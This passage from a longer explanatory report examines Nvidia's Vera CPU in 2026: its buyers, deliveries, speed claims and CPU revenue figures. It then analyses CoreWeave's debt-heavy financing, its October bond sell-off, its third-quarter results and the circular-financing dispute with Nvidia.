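The main obstacle is that many companies depend on older or specialized programs that exist only for x86, though common tools such as Linux and Python already run on Arm, and Amazon has long offered its own Arm server chip, Graviton. TACC's *Vista* (2024) describes the center's Grace-based supercomputer as a departure from the x86 chips in its earlier systems. A research center can help its users recompile their programs, but a cloud company has less control over what its customers run.

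Agents add to this problem because an agent that repairs a company's x86 software has to test it in an environment like the one where the company runs it. Even if the agent's own tools run well on Vera, the tests may still need an x86 machine.

A buyer may also want to avoid relying on Nvidia for another part. CoreWeave already depended on Nvidia for GPUs, but it could have AMD and Intel compete for its CPU orders. Buyers of Nvidia's eight-GPU Rubin system can choose either Vera or x86 CPUs, while the 72-GPU system comes only with Vera.

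Price was the biggest unknown in January. Zuhair expected Vera alone to be much cheaper than a full rack of CPUs and GPUs, and TechRadar's *AI is entering its next frontier* suggested it might lower the cost of entry for some customers. But a company that needs only CPUs would compare Vera with an AMD or Intel server, and neither Huang nor the joint release gave a price to compare. Buyers also could not install the chip yet. In March, Nvidia said its partners would begin selling Vera in the second half of the year.

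## March to December 2026: who has bought Vera and how it performs

Nvidia delivered the first Vera server without GPUs to the AI company Anthropic, not CoreWeave, in May 2026. By the end of August it had delivered others to OpenAI, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Oracle and Amazon Web Services (AWS). CoreWeave received one of the first Vera Rubin GPU racks, which contain Vera chips, but as of early December neither it nor Nvidia appears to have announced that CoreWeave has installed Vera servers without GPUs.

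### The launch and the lists of customers

In February 2026, before Vera's launch, Meta and Nvidia announced that Meta would run large numbers of the older Grace CPUs without GPUs and might deploy Vera on a large scale in 2027.

Nvidia launched Vera on 16 March. It named eight companies that were "collaborating" with it to deploy the chip: Alibaba, ByteDance, Meta, Oracle and four neoclouds, including CoreWeave. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, was adopting Vera, and four research centers in Germany and the United States planned to adopt it. Nvidia gave no quantities or prices.

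On 31 May, at a conference in Taipei, Nvidia (2026) published a longer list and said systems would be available from that fall. Its summary described Anthropic, OpenAI, CoreWeave and Oracle as "planning to adopt" Vera, but further down Nvidia described the same companies as "exploring" it and Anthropic as "evaluating" it. The New York Stock Exchange went further and said it would use Vera to expand the systems that handle its 1.1 trillion messages a day. Alibaba and Meta, both on the March list, were missing from this one, though Nvidia did not say either had changed its plans.

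### The first servers

Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, delivered the first Vera servers by hand. The May deliveries began at Anthropic's San Francisco offices, according to Nvidia's blog (Nvidia, 2026). Buck took AWS its first Vera server in late August. These were publicity events involving one server at a time, and some of the recipients were still deciding whether to buy more. SpaceXAI, for example, was evaluating Vera for reinforcement learning.

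TACC, the Texas supercomputing center, and Redpanda, a data company, had both tested Vera by the March launch.

Oracle has announced the largest plan, to install "hundreds of thousands" of Vera CPUs starting in 2026. If that means 200,000, they would fill about 780 of Nvidia's 256-chip racks, and the processors alone would draw 50 to 90 megawatts. Nvidia calls Oracle the first cloud provider to deploy Vera "at hyperscale", but Oracle has not disclosed how many it has installed.

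Nvidia was shipping Vera in volume by late August. In Nvidia's *Q2 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Colette Kress, then the company's chief financial officer, told investors that it was shipping to Oracle and SpaceXAI and would start shipping to AWS that quarter. AWS was also taking 2 million more GPUs by mid-2028, along with Vera CPUs, both in Rubin systems and on their own. AWS is a notable customer because Amazon designs its own Arm server CPU.

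| Customer | Known progress with Vera outside GPU systems |
|---|---|
| Oracle | First server in May; shipments under way in August; plans for hundreds of thousands |
| SpaceXAI | First server in May; shipments under way in August |
| AWS | First server in August; further shipments due to begin that quarter |
| Anthropic | First server in May; evaluating further use |
| OpenAI | First server in May |
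| TACC | Tests by March; installation in the Horizon supercomputer planned for 2026 |
| DKRZ, Germany's climate computing center | Chose Vera for its next supercomputer |
| CoreWeave | Plans to install CPU racks in the second half of 2026 |

DKRZ's choice became public on 16 November, when Nvidia announced a rack of 192 Vera CPUs for scientific computing. Server makers will begin shipping the rack in early 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026).

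Nvidia is also extending Vera to smaller GPU servers. On 1 December it announced servers that combine Vera with its RTX Pro GPUs, and Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and others should begin selling them in the first half of 2027 (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers*). Those sales will add to the number of Vera chips in use without showing whether customers want the CPU by itself.

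### What CoreWeave has installed

CoreWeave expected to be among the first to put both the Vera Rubin NVL72 and the Vera CPU rack into production in the second half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave launches latest Nvidia instances, adds Weights & Biases tools*. The NVL72 has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, while the CPU rack has no GPUs.

CoreWeave has clearly done the first of these. According to Nvidia, by 21 July it had become the first AI cloud company to run and validate an NVL72. Nvidia began production shipments in August. CoreWeave's tests showed ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per megawatt as the previous system. That result is for the whole rack, in which the GPUs do most of the computing, so it is almost no evidence of how Vera performs. CoreWeave offers Vera Rubin to "select customers".

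The evidence shows only plans for the CPU rack, and there is no public sign that a CoreWeave customer can rent a Vera server without GPUs. Nvidia listed CoreWeave in March and again in May among the cloud companies planning to deploy Vera. In August, Kress did not mention CoreWeave when she named the "lead partners" already receiving the chip or about to receive it. CoreWeave may have installed some CPU racks without announcing them, and it had until the end of December to meet its own forecast.

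On the public record, CoreWeave lost the race that Jensen Huang described in January. This probably matters little to its business, because Anthropic and OpenAI both use its data centers and could ask it to install Vera if their tests of the chip go well.

### What "1.8 times faster" means

Nvidia has made several claims about Vera's speed, and they are not all about the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Nvidia's claim | Compared with |
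|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 50% faster and twice as efficient | "Traditional rack-scale CPUs" |
| 20 May | Up to 1.5 times the performance per core and twice the performance per watt | x86 alternatives |
| 31 May | Tasks completed 1.8 times faster | x86 CPUs |
| July | Twice the single-threaded performance | "Competing chiplet designs" |
| 16 November | 1.9 times the performance, and 2.4 times the performance per watt | x86 CPUs, in scientific computing |

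The best-known claim, 1.8 times, comes from the May announcement in Taipei. Nvidia did not name the x86 chips it had tested, list the tasks or say how much power either side used. Power matters because Vera can run at 250 to 450 watts. A result at 450 watts would be less impressive if the x86 chip had used 300, and would not apply to a customer who ran Vera at 250.

Nvidia later described the figure on its blog as "up to" 1.8 times the performance per core on agent workloads. Kress told investors in August that it came from "the spec benchmark", but did not specify which SPEC test Nvidia had used. SPEC is an industry body that publishes standard tests, and its best-known CPU tests time ordinary programs such as compilers. Those programs resemble the tools that agents use, but the tests don't involve an agent or a model.

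"1.8 times faster" apparently means 80 percent faster, since Nvidia advertises that its CPU rack completes work "up to 80% faster" than traditional equipment. A job that takes ten minutes on the x86 chip would then take about five and a half on Vera. An agent's whole task would speed up less. In the invented bug-fixing example from the previous section, making the slow CPU 1.8 times as fast would cut the total from 60 seconds to about 42, making the whole task 1.4 times as fast.

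A claim about each core is also a poor guide to the performance of the whole chip, which depends on the number of cores. If all cores were busy and each of Vera's 88 did 1.8 times as much work as each core of a 128-core AMD chip, Vera would do about 24 percent more work in total. An x86 chip with 159 or more of those AMD cores would do more than Vera.

The efficiency claims imply a fairly modest saving in power. If the November figures come from the same runs, Vera did 1.9 times as much work as the x86 system while using about four-fifths of the power. Those runs used OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids. Such simulations depend heavily on memory bandwidth, one of Vera's strengths.

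### Tests outside Nvidia

The most useful outside result comes from DeepInfra, a cloud company that rents out AI models. It designed and ran its own benchmark on the software it uses to run agents for customers. Vera was up to 2.2 times as fast as other CPUs at orchestration, the work of directing an agent's steps, and could support up to 1.6 times as many agents at once at the same quality of service.

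The 1.6 figure is probably the better guide to cost. A company that needs 1,000 servers to run its agents could manage with 625 Vera servers, and would save money if each cost less than 1.6 times as much to buy and run as a rival server. But both figures are maximums, and Nvidia did not name the rival CPUs when it published them. DeepInfra designed its test independently, but it was in Nvidia's early-access program, so it was hardly a disinterested reviewer.

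Redpanda, whose software moves streams of messages between programs, reported a larger gain, with message delays up to 5.5 times shorter on Vera than on other systems it had tested. Redpanda is working with Nvidia on the New York Stock Exchange project and later joined the list of companies planning to deploy Vera. TACC ran six scientific programs on the chip and called the early results "impressive", but gave no figures in Nvidia's announcement.

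Phoronix, a website that tests hardware with open-source programs, has no such stake in Vera. According to Nvidia, Phoronix found Vera the fastest CPU overall in tests that included compiling code, running Python and Java, and processing databases. Nvidia did not include the scores. "Overall" suggests an average, and Vera could have the best average even if AMD or Intel chips were faster in some tests. A buyer whose work resembles one of the tests would need the score for that test more than the average.

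None of these results includes a price, so they cannot show whether Vera does more work per dollar.

### The $20 billion of CPU sales

Nvidia's executives have given conflicting accounts of how much of its CPU revenue comes from standalone chips. On 20 May, Kress told investors that the company had "visibility to nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year" (Nvidia, *Q1 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). When an analyst later asked whether that figure included the Vera chips in Vera Rubin systems, Huang replied, "The $20 billion is for standalone CPU."

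Nvidia then corrected Huang, telling reporters that the figure includes Grace and Vera chips sold with GPUs as well as those sold alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU*. This fits what Kress said in August, when she spoke of "approximately $20 billion in total server CPUs". Huang's answer is therefore not good evidence that Nvidia will sell $20 billion of standalone chips.

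Dean McCarron, president of the market research firm Mercury Research, thought Nvidia could reach the $20 billion total with few standalone sales. Leaked Morgan Stanley estimates put the price of a Vera chip at about $5,000 for large cloud companies buying NVL72 racks. At that price, $20 billion is 4 million chips. McCarron said Nvidia was already on track to deliver nearly that many CPUs in its GPU systems in fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027.

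Nvidia's later figures make this explanation harder to accept, because many of those 4 million chips would be Grace CPUs. Kress said in August that Grace had brought in just over $5 billion in the previous 12 months. Production shipments of Vera Rubin only began that month, so Vera had less than half the fiscal year to supply the rest.

Rubin systems probably contribute little CPU revenue in that time. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue from Vera Rubin at $40 billion per gigawatt and said a 4.25-gigawatt site could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. That is roughly $227,000 for every two GPUs, including networking and other equipment. Each pair comes with one Vera chip, which at $5,000 is about 2 percent of the total. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). At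 that share, about $440 million of it would be for Vera chips. This $20 billion is different from the $20 billion CPU figure.

| Possible sources of $20 billion in CPU revenue, fiscal 2027 | Rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Grace, at the pace of the previous 12 months | a little over $5 billion |
| Vera in Rubin GPU systems, if sales triple in the last quarter | under $2 billion |
| Standalone Vera, or revenue this estimate misses | about $13 billion |

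At $5,000 each, $13 billion would buy 2.6 million standalone chips. If Oracle bought 500,000, they would account for only $2.5 billion of that. Nvidia may have other very large customers it has not named, but there are two simpler explanations. Nvidia may attribute more than $5,000 of a GPU system's price to the CPU. McCarron noted that the total depends partly on how Nvidia allocates revenue, so it could report higher CPU sales without selling more chips. Or some of the $20 billion may be orders that Nvidia will fill after January. Kress forecast revenue "this year" in May, but in August she said only that Nvidia continued to see demand for about $20 billion, without giving a date.

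She also expected CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. Neither statement separates standalone chips from the rest, so the size of the business Huang announced in January is still unknown.

Supply may limit standalone Vera sales. Huang expected Nvidia to be short of supply throughout Vera Rubin's life. If Vera chips are scarce, Nvidia has a strong reason to put them in GPU systems, where each one helps bring in more than $200,000. If GPUs or memory run short first, Nvidia can sell the spare CPUs separately.

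Huang will not make the decision, because Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November and Kress became interim chief executive. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, found no sign that his departure had disrupted the company's plans. Nvidia raised its forecast of total revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from about 70 to about 75 percent.

### AMD, Intel and the size of the market

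AMD and Intel sold nearly 20 million server CPUs in 2025, and Tom's Hardware put the x86 server market at about $30 billion. Nvidia's $20 billion is equal to two-thirds of that market. If AMD's and Intel's sales stayed the same, Nvidia would have 40 percent of a larger, $50 billion market and, with 4 million chips, about 17 percent of the units.

The gap between those shares reflects Nvidia's higher prices. The average AMD server CPU sold for about $1,325 and the average Intel one for about $1,125, roughly a quarter of the estimated price of a Vera. These averages include many smaller chips, so they don't show what Vera's direct rivals cost.

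Many of Nvidia's CPUs also go into GPU systems that come only with an Nvidia CPU. AMD and Intel lose a possible sale when a customer buys one of these systems, but the customer has not chosen Nvidia's CPU over theirs. Standalone sales would be much better evidence that customers prefer Nvidia's CPUs.

Kress described Vera's opportunity as a $200 billion market. That is nearly seven times the current x86 server market, so it depends on a very large increase in the number of agents and in what companies will pay for the CPUs that run them. AMD and Intel would also benefit from that growth.

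In June 2025 AMD announced a server chip, code-named Venice, with up to 256 cores, almost three times as many as Vera. Nvidia chose fewer, faster cores. Intel, which is partly a partner of Nvidia, agreed in September 2025 to build x86 CPUs for Nvidia's AI systems, so Nvidia evidently expects some of its customers to keep using x86.

C.R. Howdyshell, chief executive of the Nvidia reseller Advizex, expects the same of ordinary companies. He told CRN that many business customers are new to Arm and comfortable with x86, and that they keep to the technical standards they have set until an alternative has proved itself. Most of the buyers Nvidia has named so far are cloud providers, AI developers and research centers rather than ordinary companies.

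## 2026: how CoreWeave has paid for its expansion

Between January and September 2026, CoreWeave arranged at least $31 billion of new funding. About 6 percent of it came from Nvidia's share purchase and about 90 percent from lenders and bond investors.

| 2026 | Type of funding | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January | Shares sold to Nvidia at $87.20 | $2 billion |
| March | Financing backed by a contract with Meta | $8.5 billion |
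| April | Shares sold to Jane Street at $109 | about $1 billion |
| April to June | Unsecured and convertible bonds | more than $10 billion |
| April to June | Term loan | $3.1 billion |
| July to September | Convertible notes | about $4.2 billion |
| July to September | Loan designed for shorter customer contracts | $2.6 billion |

The Energy Mag reported the second-quarter amounts, and Dina (2026) reported the third-quarter ones in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. CoreWeave draws some of its loans in stages, so it may not have received all of this money by September.

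CoreWeave's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus what it pays for equipment, was negative $4.7 billion in the first quarter, negative $5.7 billion in the second and negative $7.5 billion in the third, according to Global Data Center Hub. The shortfall totaled $17.9 billion over the nine months.

The number of shares CoreWeave had to sell to raise $1 billion fell in the spring and then rose sharply. Nvidia received about 11.5 million shares for each $1 billion it invested in January. Jane Street, a trading firm that was already a customer and shareholder, received about 9.2 million per $1 billion in April. By 10 November, CoreWeave's share price had fallen to roughly $49, so raising $1 billion would have taken more than 20 million shares.

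During the third quarter the company also set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares, equal to about 6 percent of its existing shares. Selling all of them would raise $3.8 billion at Jane Street's price, or $1.7 billion at $49.

### Borrowing against Meta's promise to pay

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay, calling the upper grades "investment grade" and the lower ones "junk". CoreWeave has a junk rating, but its March financing was rated investment grade because lenders could rely on payments from Meta, the owner of Facebook.

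CoreWeave pays 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate on the floating-rate part of the $8.5 billion, and about 5.9 percent on the fixed-rate part. These terms come from *英伟达“亲儿子”跌三成后业绩超预期，盘前大涨11%* (2026), an account of Bloomberg's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Under its May 2024 facility, CoreWeave paid 6 points above the benchmark even on borrowing tied to its strongest customers' contracts. On $8.5 billion, the 3.75-point difference is about $320 million a year.

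Unsecured bondholders of the parent company have a weaker claim than lenders to its subsidiaries. The parent's main assets are those subsidiaries, and a subsidiary that has borrowed against a customer's contract has to pay its own lender before it passes any money to the parent.

Suppose a subsidiary collects $300 million a year when all its machines work, and its customer pays only for working machines. The subsidiary spends $60 million a year on running costs and $180 million on loan payments. Its parent owes bondholders $40 million a year, and the parent's only income is what the subsidiary has left.

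| Invented figures, $ million a year | Customer pays | Running costs | Secured lender receives | Left for the parent | Bondholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All machines working | 300 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 40 |
| 10% not working | 270 | 60 | 180 | 30 | 30 |
| 20% not working | 240 | 60 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% not working | 210 | 60 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

With a fifth of the machines out of order, the secured lender is still paid in full and the bondholders receive nothing. In the last row, the secured lender is $30 million short, but it can seize the machines and the rights to the customer's payments, while the bondholders have no specific assets to seize.

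Contract-backed loans and bonds are also repaid differently. The borrower repays a contract-backed loan as its customer pays, so the lender may have most of its money back before the contract ends. A company usually repays a bond in full on its final date, and if it is still spending more than it earns, it will probably have to borrow again to do so. The bondholder therefore depends on other investors being willing to lend in, say, 2031.

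CoreWeave does not keep the two kinds of debt fully separate. It owed $46.9 billion at the end of September, including $41.6 billion of "recourse" debt, which gives creditors a claim on the company beyond any particular collateral. That is probably too much to be unsecured bonds alone. If so, some secured lenders could collect from the parent whatever their collateral does not cover, in competition with the bondholders.

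Convertible notes are also mostly unsecured, but investors can exchange them for shares at a price set in advance, and they accept lower interest in return. This option is valuable while the share price is near the exchange price. If the shares fall far below it, investors will want cash when the notes come due. CoreWeave sold about $4.2 billion of convertible notes in the quarter before its shares collapsed, so it is now more likely to have to repay them in cash.

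### Bond yields

A bond's yield is the annual return an investor earns by buying the bond at its current price and holding it until the borrower repays it, provided the borrower makes every payment.

A company issues a hypothetical bond that pays $10 a year for five years and then repays $100. An investor who buys it for $100 earns 10 percent a year. If the price drops to $80, the company's payments don't change, so the next buyer still gets $10 a year, which is 12.5 percent of $80, and also gains $20 when the company repays the $100. Together, these bring the yield to about 16 percent a year.

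A rise in yields indicates that investors would demand more interest on new CoreWeave bonds, but it does not increase the interest on bonds the company has already sold. Borrowing $1 billion at 16 percent costs $160 million a year in interest, compared with $59 million at the fixed rate on the Meta-backed financing.

### The October sell-off

CoreWeave's bonds had been losing value for about a month before its shares fell sharply. On Tuesday 13 October the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart on X in which the yield on a $1.25 billion batch of the bonds briefly passed 15 percent. Elon Musk replied "Yikes". CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5 percent the next day, according to *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026). Oracle, which has also borrowed heavily to build data centers, fell 8.8 percent, and Dell, which sells servers to neoclouds,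 fell 11.3 percent.

The yield on bonds that CoreWeave issued in April and must repay in 2031 rose above 16 percent on Thursday. Insuring the company's debt against default cost around 10 percent of the insured amount each year. That price implied a nearly 63 percent chance of default within five years, compared with about 30 percent a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). Investors probably thought default was less likely than that, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

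Analysts at BCA Research blamed the sell-off on a high inflation figure, which raised fears of higher interest rates. KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses* quoted their note, which called CoreWeave "a highly indebted play on future data center demand". On this view, other technology shares fell less because those companies depend less on borrowing.

According to 凤凰网, Bloomberg also reported that a CoreWeave co-founder had caused panic among bond and share investors that month while describing the company's borrowing plans. 凤凰网 doesn't name the co-founder or quote the remarks, so it is hard to judge whether the plans were larger than investors had expected or investors had become less willing to finance them.

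The chart can explain only part of the fall. By the close on 15 October, the shares had lost about a fifth of their value since the start of the month. They lost more than 40 percent over all of October, according to trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026), an Austrian news agency report. They must therefore have fallen by about another quarter in the second half of the month, when the chart was no longer new.

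Microsoft, CoreWeave's largest customer in 2025, added to the worry when it attributed its lower capital spending partly to delays at unnamed neoclouds. It was also supervising some projects more closely and leaving others that it considered too risky. In early November, voters in several US elections then chose candidates who opposed new data centers. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called for an immediate pause in building them, and CoreWeave wrote to Hinojosa offering to cooperate.

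Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the market was acting irrationally and that the backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations". The backlog was $104 billion in June, about twice the debt. That ratio overstates CoreWeave's ability to repay, because the same revenue must also cover rent, electricity and staff, and the company has yet to buy much of the equipment it needs to earn it. The backlog does support the debt in a narrower sense, because it gives lenders named customers with fixed obligations, which made the Meta-backed financing possible.

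Some professional investors sided with Intrator. Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, which owns CoreWeave shares, said the critics were wrong (Edwards, 2026, *CoreWeave investor explains...*). Analysts at the bank Truist called the funding fears exaggerated because higher prices and larger prepayments reduce a neocloud's need for outside money. Luis Alvarado of the Wells Fargo Investment Institute disagreed, calling CoreWeave's balance sheet "relatively bad" compared with those of other neoclouds.

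By 10 November CoreWeave's shares had fallen 32 percent since the start of the year, to near the average price Nvidia had paid for its whole stake.

### Results for the third quarter

CoreWeave published its third-quarter results that evening. Revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168 percent from a year earlier, and the net loss was $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). The backlog had grown by more than 25 percent in three months, to $132.5 billion.

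Adjusted operating income was $379 million, above the $200 million to $260 million that managers had forecast. This measure is the profit from running the business before interest, tax and the cost of paying employees in shares. Without that adjustment, operating income was $207 million, after three quarterly losses.

Higher prices helped. Managers said CoreWeave had raised prices by about 25 percent across its products in July and by another 10 percent later in the quarter. Rental prices for its older Ampere and Hopper GPUs, such as the A100 and H100, were 30 to 50 percent higher than in the second quarter. These increases are good evidence against the claim that GPUs lose their earning power within a few years, and they cover more of the business than the single H100 renewal that Intrator cited in 2025. Global Data Center Hub cautioned that part of the improvement came from scarcity, which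 will end when supply catches up. Many of CoreWeave's loans will still be outstanding when that happens.

CoreWeave raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $13 billion and $13.3 billion. It expected capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion, compared with the $35 billion to $39 billion it had forecast in August. The new forecasts imply nearly three dollars of capital spending for every dollar of revenue. Nvidia's $2 billion is about 5 percent of the capital spending forecast for the year.

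### Whether profit can catch up with interest

Net interest was $846 million in the third quarter, more than twice adjusted operating income. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Bloomberg that the results were very good but that CoreWeave was still "a structurally challenged business". He thinks interest so far above operating income means the data centers do not earn enough to repay the debt that financed them. Intrator replied that operating income is growing much faster than interest and that CoreWeave should make a net profit in 2028.

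| $ million | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 1,370 | 2,575 | 3,661 | about 4,700–5,000 |
| Adjusted operating income | about 217 | about 129 | 379 | 747–847 |
| Net interest | 310 | 640 | 846 | 1,050–1,150 |
| Operating income as a percentage of interest | 70% | 20% | 45% | 65–81% |
| Net loss | 110 | 626 | 709 | no forecast |

The second-quarter interest and loss come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (2026). The fourth-quarter revenue and operating income are CoreWeave's full-year forecasts minus the totals for the first three quarters, and the two earlier operating income figures are calculated from its profit margins.

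Luria and Intrator are each right about a different period. Over the year to September, interest grew by 173 percent and adjusted operating income by about 75 percent, which supports Luria. Between the second and third quarters, operating income rose by about $250 million and interest by $206 million, which supports Intrator. If CoreWeave meets its forecast, operating income will again rise by more than interest in the fourth quarter. Even then, it will cover roughly the same share of interest as in autumn 2025, when it covered 70 percent of a much smaller bill.

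CoreWeave expects annualized revenue of more than $30 billion by the end of 2027. Interest at the fourth-quarter rate is $4.2 billion to $4.6 billion a year, so covering it on $30 billion of revenue would require an adjusted operating margin of about 15 percent. The margin was 15.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 10.4 percent a year later, so 15 percent is plausible. But CoreWeave will have borrowed more by then, and it also has to cover the share-based pay that the adjusted figure leaves out. Meeting the 2028 target may therefore require a margin nearer 20 percent, unless revenue grows well beyond $30 billion.

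Operating income understates the cash available for interest because CoreWeave first subtracts depreciation, a charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its working life. CoreWeave pays no cash when it records this charge, so it can keep paying interest while reporting large losses. A lender whose loan ends before the GPUs wear out may care more about cash than about operating income. Depreciation matters more to shareholders, because CoreWeave will have to replace the GPUs to stay in business.

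CoreWeave paid an average interest rate of 7.9 percent on its debt. At that rate, the interest it forecast for the fourth quarter would imply roughly $53 billion to $58 billion of debt, well above the $46.9 billion it owed in September. The company evidently expected to keep borrowing during the quarter, in part by drawing on loans it had already arranged.

### Customers' money

CoreWeave's operations brought in $1.98 billion of cash in the third quarter. Customers' payments for computing that CoreWeave had not yet supplied added $2.13 billion to this figure. Without them, the operations would have used slightly more cash than they produced. The largest reduction in cash came from a $1.74 billion increase in unpaid customer bills. Some of the customers who owed money may also have paid in advance on other contracts.

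Intrator expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months (24/7 Wall St., *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout*, 2026). That is nearly as much as the $9.4 billion in cash CoreWeave paid for equipment in the third quarter. More than $3 billion of the expected money relates to equipment already in operation.

Borrowing $9 billion at CoreWeave's average rate would cost about $710 million a year in interest. Prepayments carry no interest, but a customer may ask for a lower price in return, and CoreWeave has not disclosed whether its customers did. Prepayments also reduce what the company can collect late in a contract. CoreWeave can cover such gaps with prepayments on new contracts, but if orders slowed, it would have to run data centers for customers who had already paid.

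24/7 Wall St. describes prepayments as funding that does not appear as debt, but CoreWeave still owes the customer computing instead of money. If a site opened late, the customer might be entitled to a partial refund, and if CoreWeave went bankrupt, the customer would probably have to seek repayment alongside other creditors. Customers have reason to accept these risks while computing is scarce, because prepaying secures them a place in the queue.

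Intrator also argued that CoreWeave signs customer contracts before it invests, so that lenders have firm commitments behind their loans. CoreWeave buys most of its GPUs this way, but it expects to commit money to some sites before it has customers for them.

### No new unsecured bonds

On the November earnings call, the chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, said that "at current yields" CoreWeave did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027. He also projected that the parent would take on less than $5 billion of new debt in that period. The two statements are compatible if yields fall or the parent offers collateral. At 16 percent, interest on $5 billion would be $800 million a year, nearly as much as CoreWeave's total net interest in the third quarter.

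The company planned to borrow against customer contracts instead. It expected to launch a new delayed draw loan within weeks, with an investment-grade rating. Early talks with lenders pointed to a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent, which according to Dina was about half the yield on CoreWeave's junk bonds. That was still at least a percentage point above the fixed rate on the Meta-backed financing in March. On a loan of the same size, the difference would add roughly $95 million to $135 million a year in interest. The increase may reflect higher interest rates in general, a contract with a less creditworthy customer, or lenders now requiring a higher yield for any exposure to CoreWeave.

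Investors welcomed the results and the change of plan. CoreWeave's shares rose about 11 percent before trading opened on 11 November, and its euro bonds gained as much as 3.6 cents, to 79.8 cents per euro of face value, their largest one-day rise since July. At that price, investors still saw a substantial risk of default. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management thought the worries would disappear if CoreWeave performed this well for several quarters in a row.

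Eight days later, the German site finanzen.net reported in *CoreWeave-Mitgründer investiert 30 Millionen US-Dollar* (2026) that Brian Venturo, one of CoreWeave's founders, was putting $30 million into the company's bonds. Someone who buys the bonds below face value profits as long as CoreWeave survives and pays its debts. The purchase is therefore some evidence that Venturo expects this, but it is weak evidence about the shares, which could stay low for years even if bondholders receive every payment.

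### What Nvidia might supply in 2027

Intrator expected prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to supply most of CoreWeave's capital in 2027, so the company planned to raise only a "limited amount" elsewhere, Wheatley reported. If CoreWeave spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, the share from prepayments and hardware partners would be at least $19 billion. Intrator did not say how much would come from customers and how much from suppliers. In the published results, he listed contract-backed financing, operating cash flow and prepayments as funding sources, but not Nvidia.

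Hardware suppliers can most easily help by letting CoreWeave pay later. Suppose CoreWeave buys $1 billion of equipment, installs it in three months and then earns $320 million a year from it after running costs. If payment is due on delivery, CoreWeave has to find the full $1 billion before the equipment earns anything. If payment is due a year later, the equipment will have earned $240 million by then, and CoreWeave will have to find only the other $760 million. It can also show lenders a working data center with a paying customer. The supplier, however, has in effect lent CoreWeave $1 billion for a year and would bear the loss if CoreWeave failed.

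CoreWeave may already receive some credit of this kind. Its reported capital spending in the third quarter was $14.5 billion, about $5 billion more than the cash it paid for equipment. The difference could include equipment it had not yet paid for and equipment it had paid for earlier but put into service that quarter.

CoreWeave has bought most of its GPUs through server makers such as Dell and owes the money to them, so Nvidia might not be the one waiting for payment. Nvidia could give the server makers more time to pay, and they could give CoreWeave more time in turn. It could also lend to CoreWeave directly or buy more of its shares. At November's price, another $2 billion would have bought about 41 million shares, compared with 23 million in January, and would have diluted the other shareholders more.

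## The dispute over circular financing, 2025 to 2026

The Federal Reserve described circular financing between suppliers and their customers in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news account of the report, the Fed found that GPU makers often guarantee the residual value of GPUs that AI companies pledge as collateral. If the chips are worth less than the agreed amount, the maker covers the difference. Such financing usually comes with a share purchase as well, and the Fed called this pattern "circular financing".

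Supplier finance is legal and common. Car makers lend to their customers, and people don't take this as a sign that the cars are unwanted. Critics of Nvidia make three more specific charges: that it is buying its own revenue, that its support hides weak demand, and that its losses would all come at once in a downturn.

### How the money goes round at CoreWeave

1. Nvidia buys $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares.
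2. With more equity in the company, lenders are willing to lend CoreWeave more.
3. CoreWeave spends most of the money on computers that contain Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia records revenue.
4. CoreWeave rents out the computers and repays its lenders from the rent.
5. If nobody rents the machines reserved under the $6.3 billion agreement of September 2025, Nvidia pays for them itself.

The third step can happen without a promise from CoreWeave, because its customers' contracts specify Nvidia chips. CoreWeave's March 2026 accounts include no guarantee from Nvidia of the kind the Fed described, so its circular financing is less tightly linked than in the Fed's example.

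Nvidia was paying CoreWeave as a customer even earlier. Parekh recalls "Project Osprey", a $1.3 billion deal in which Nvidia rented its own chips back from CoreWeave.

### Whether Nvidia is buying its own revenue

Taken literally, the charge is wrong, because Nvidia's share purchase plus a year of rent at the first quarter's rate of $60 million comes to about 6 percent of CoreWeave's planned capital spending for 2026. Lenders, bond investors and CoreWeave's other customers supplied nearly all the rest.

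A more careful version of the charge concerns the borrowing that Nvidia's money makes possible. The next table starts with $2 billion of new shares and assumes CoreWeave spends 60 percent of everything it raises on Nvidia's products. The 60 percent figure and the borrowing ratios are invented.

| Borrowed for each $1 of new shares | Total to spend | Spent on Nvidia products | Nvidia's sales for each $1 it invested |
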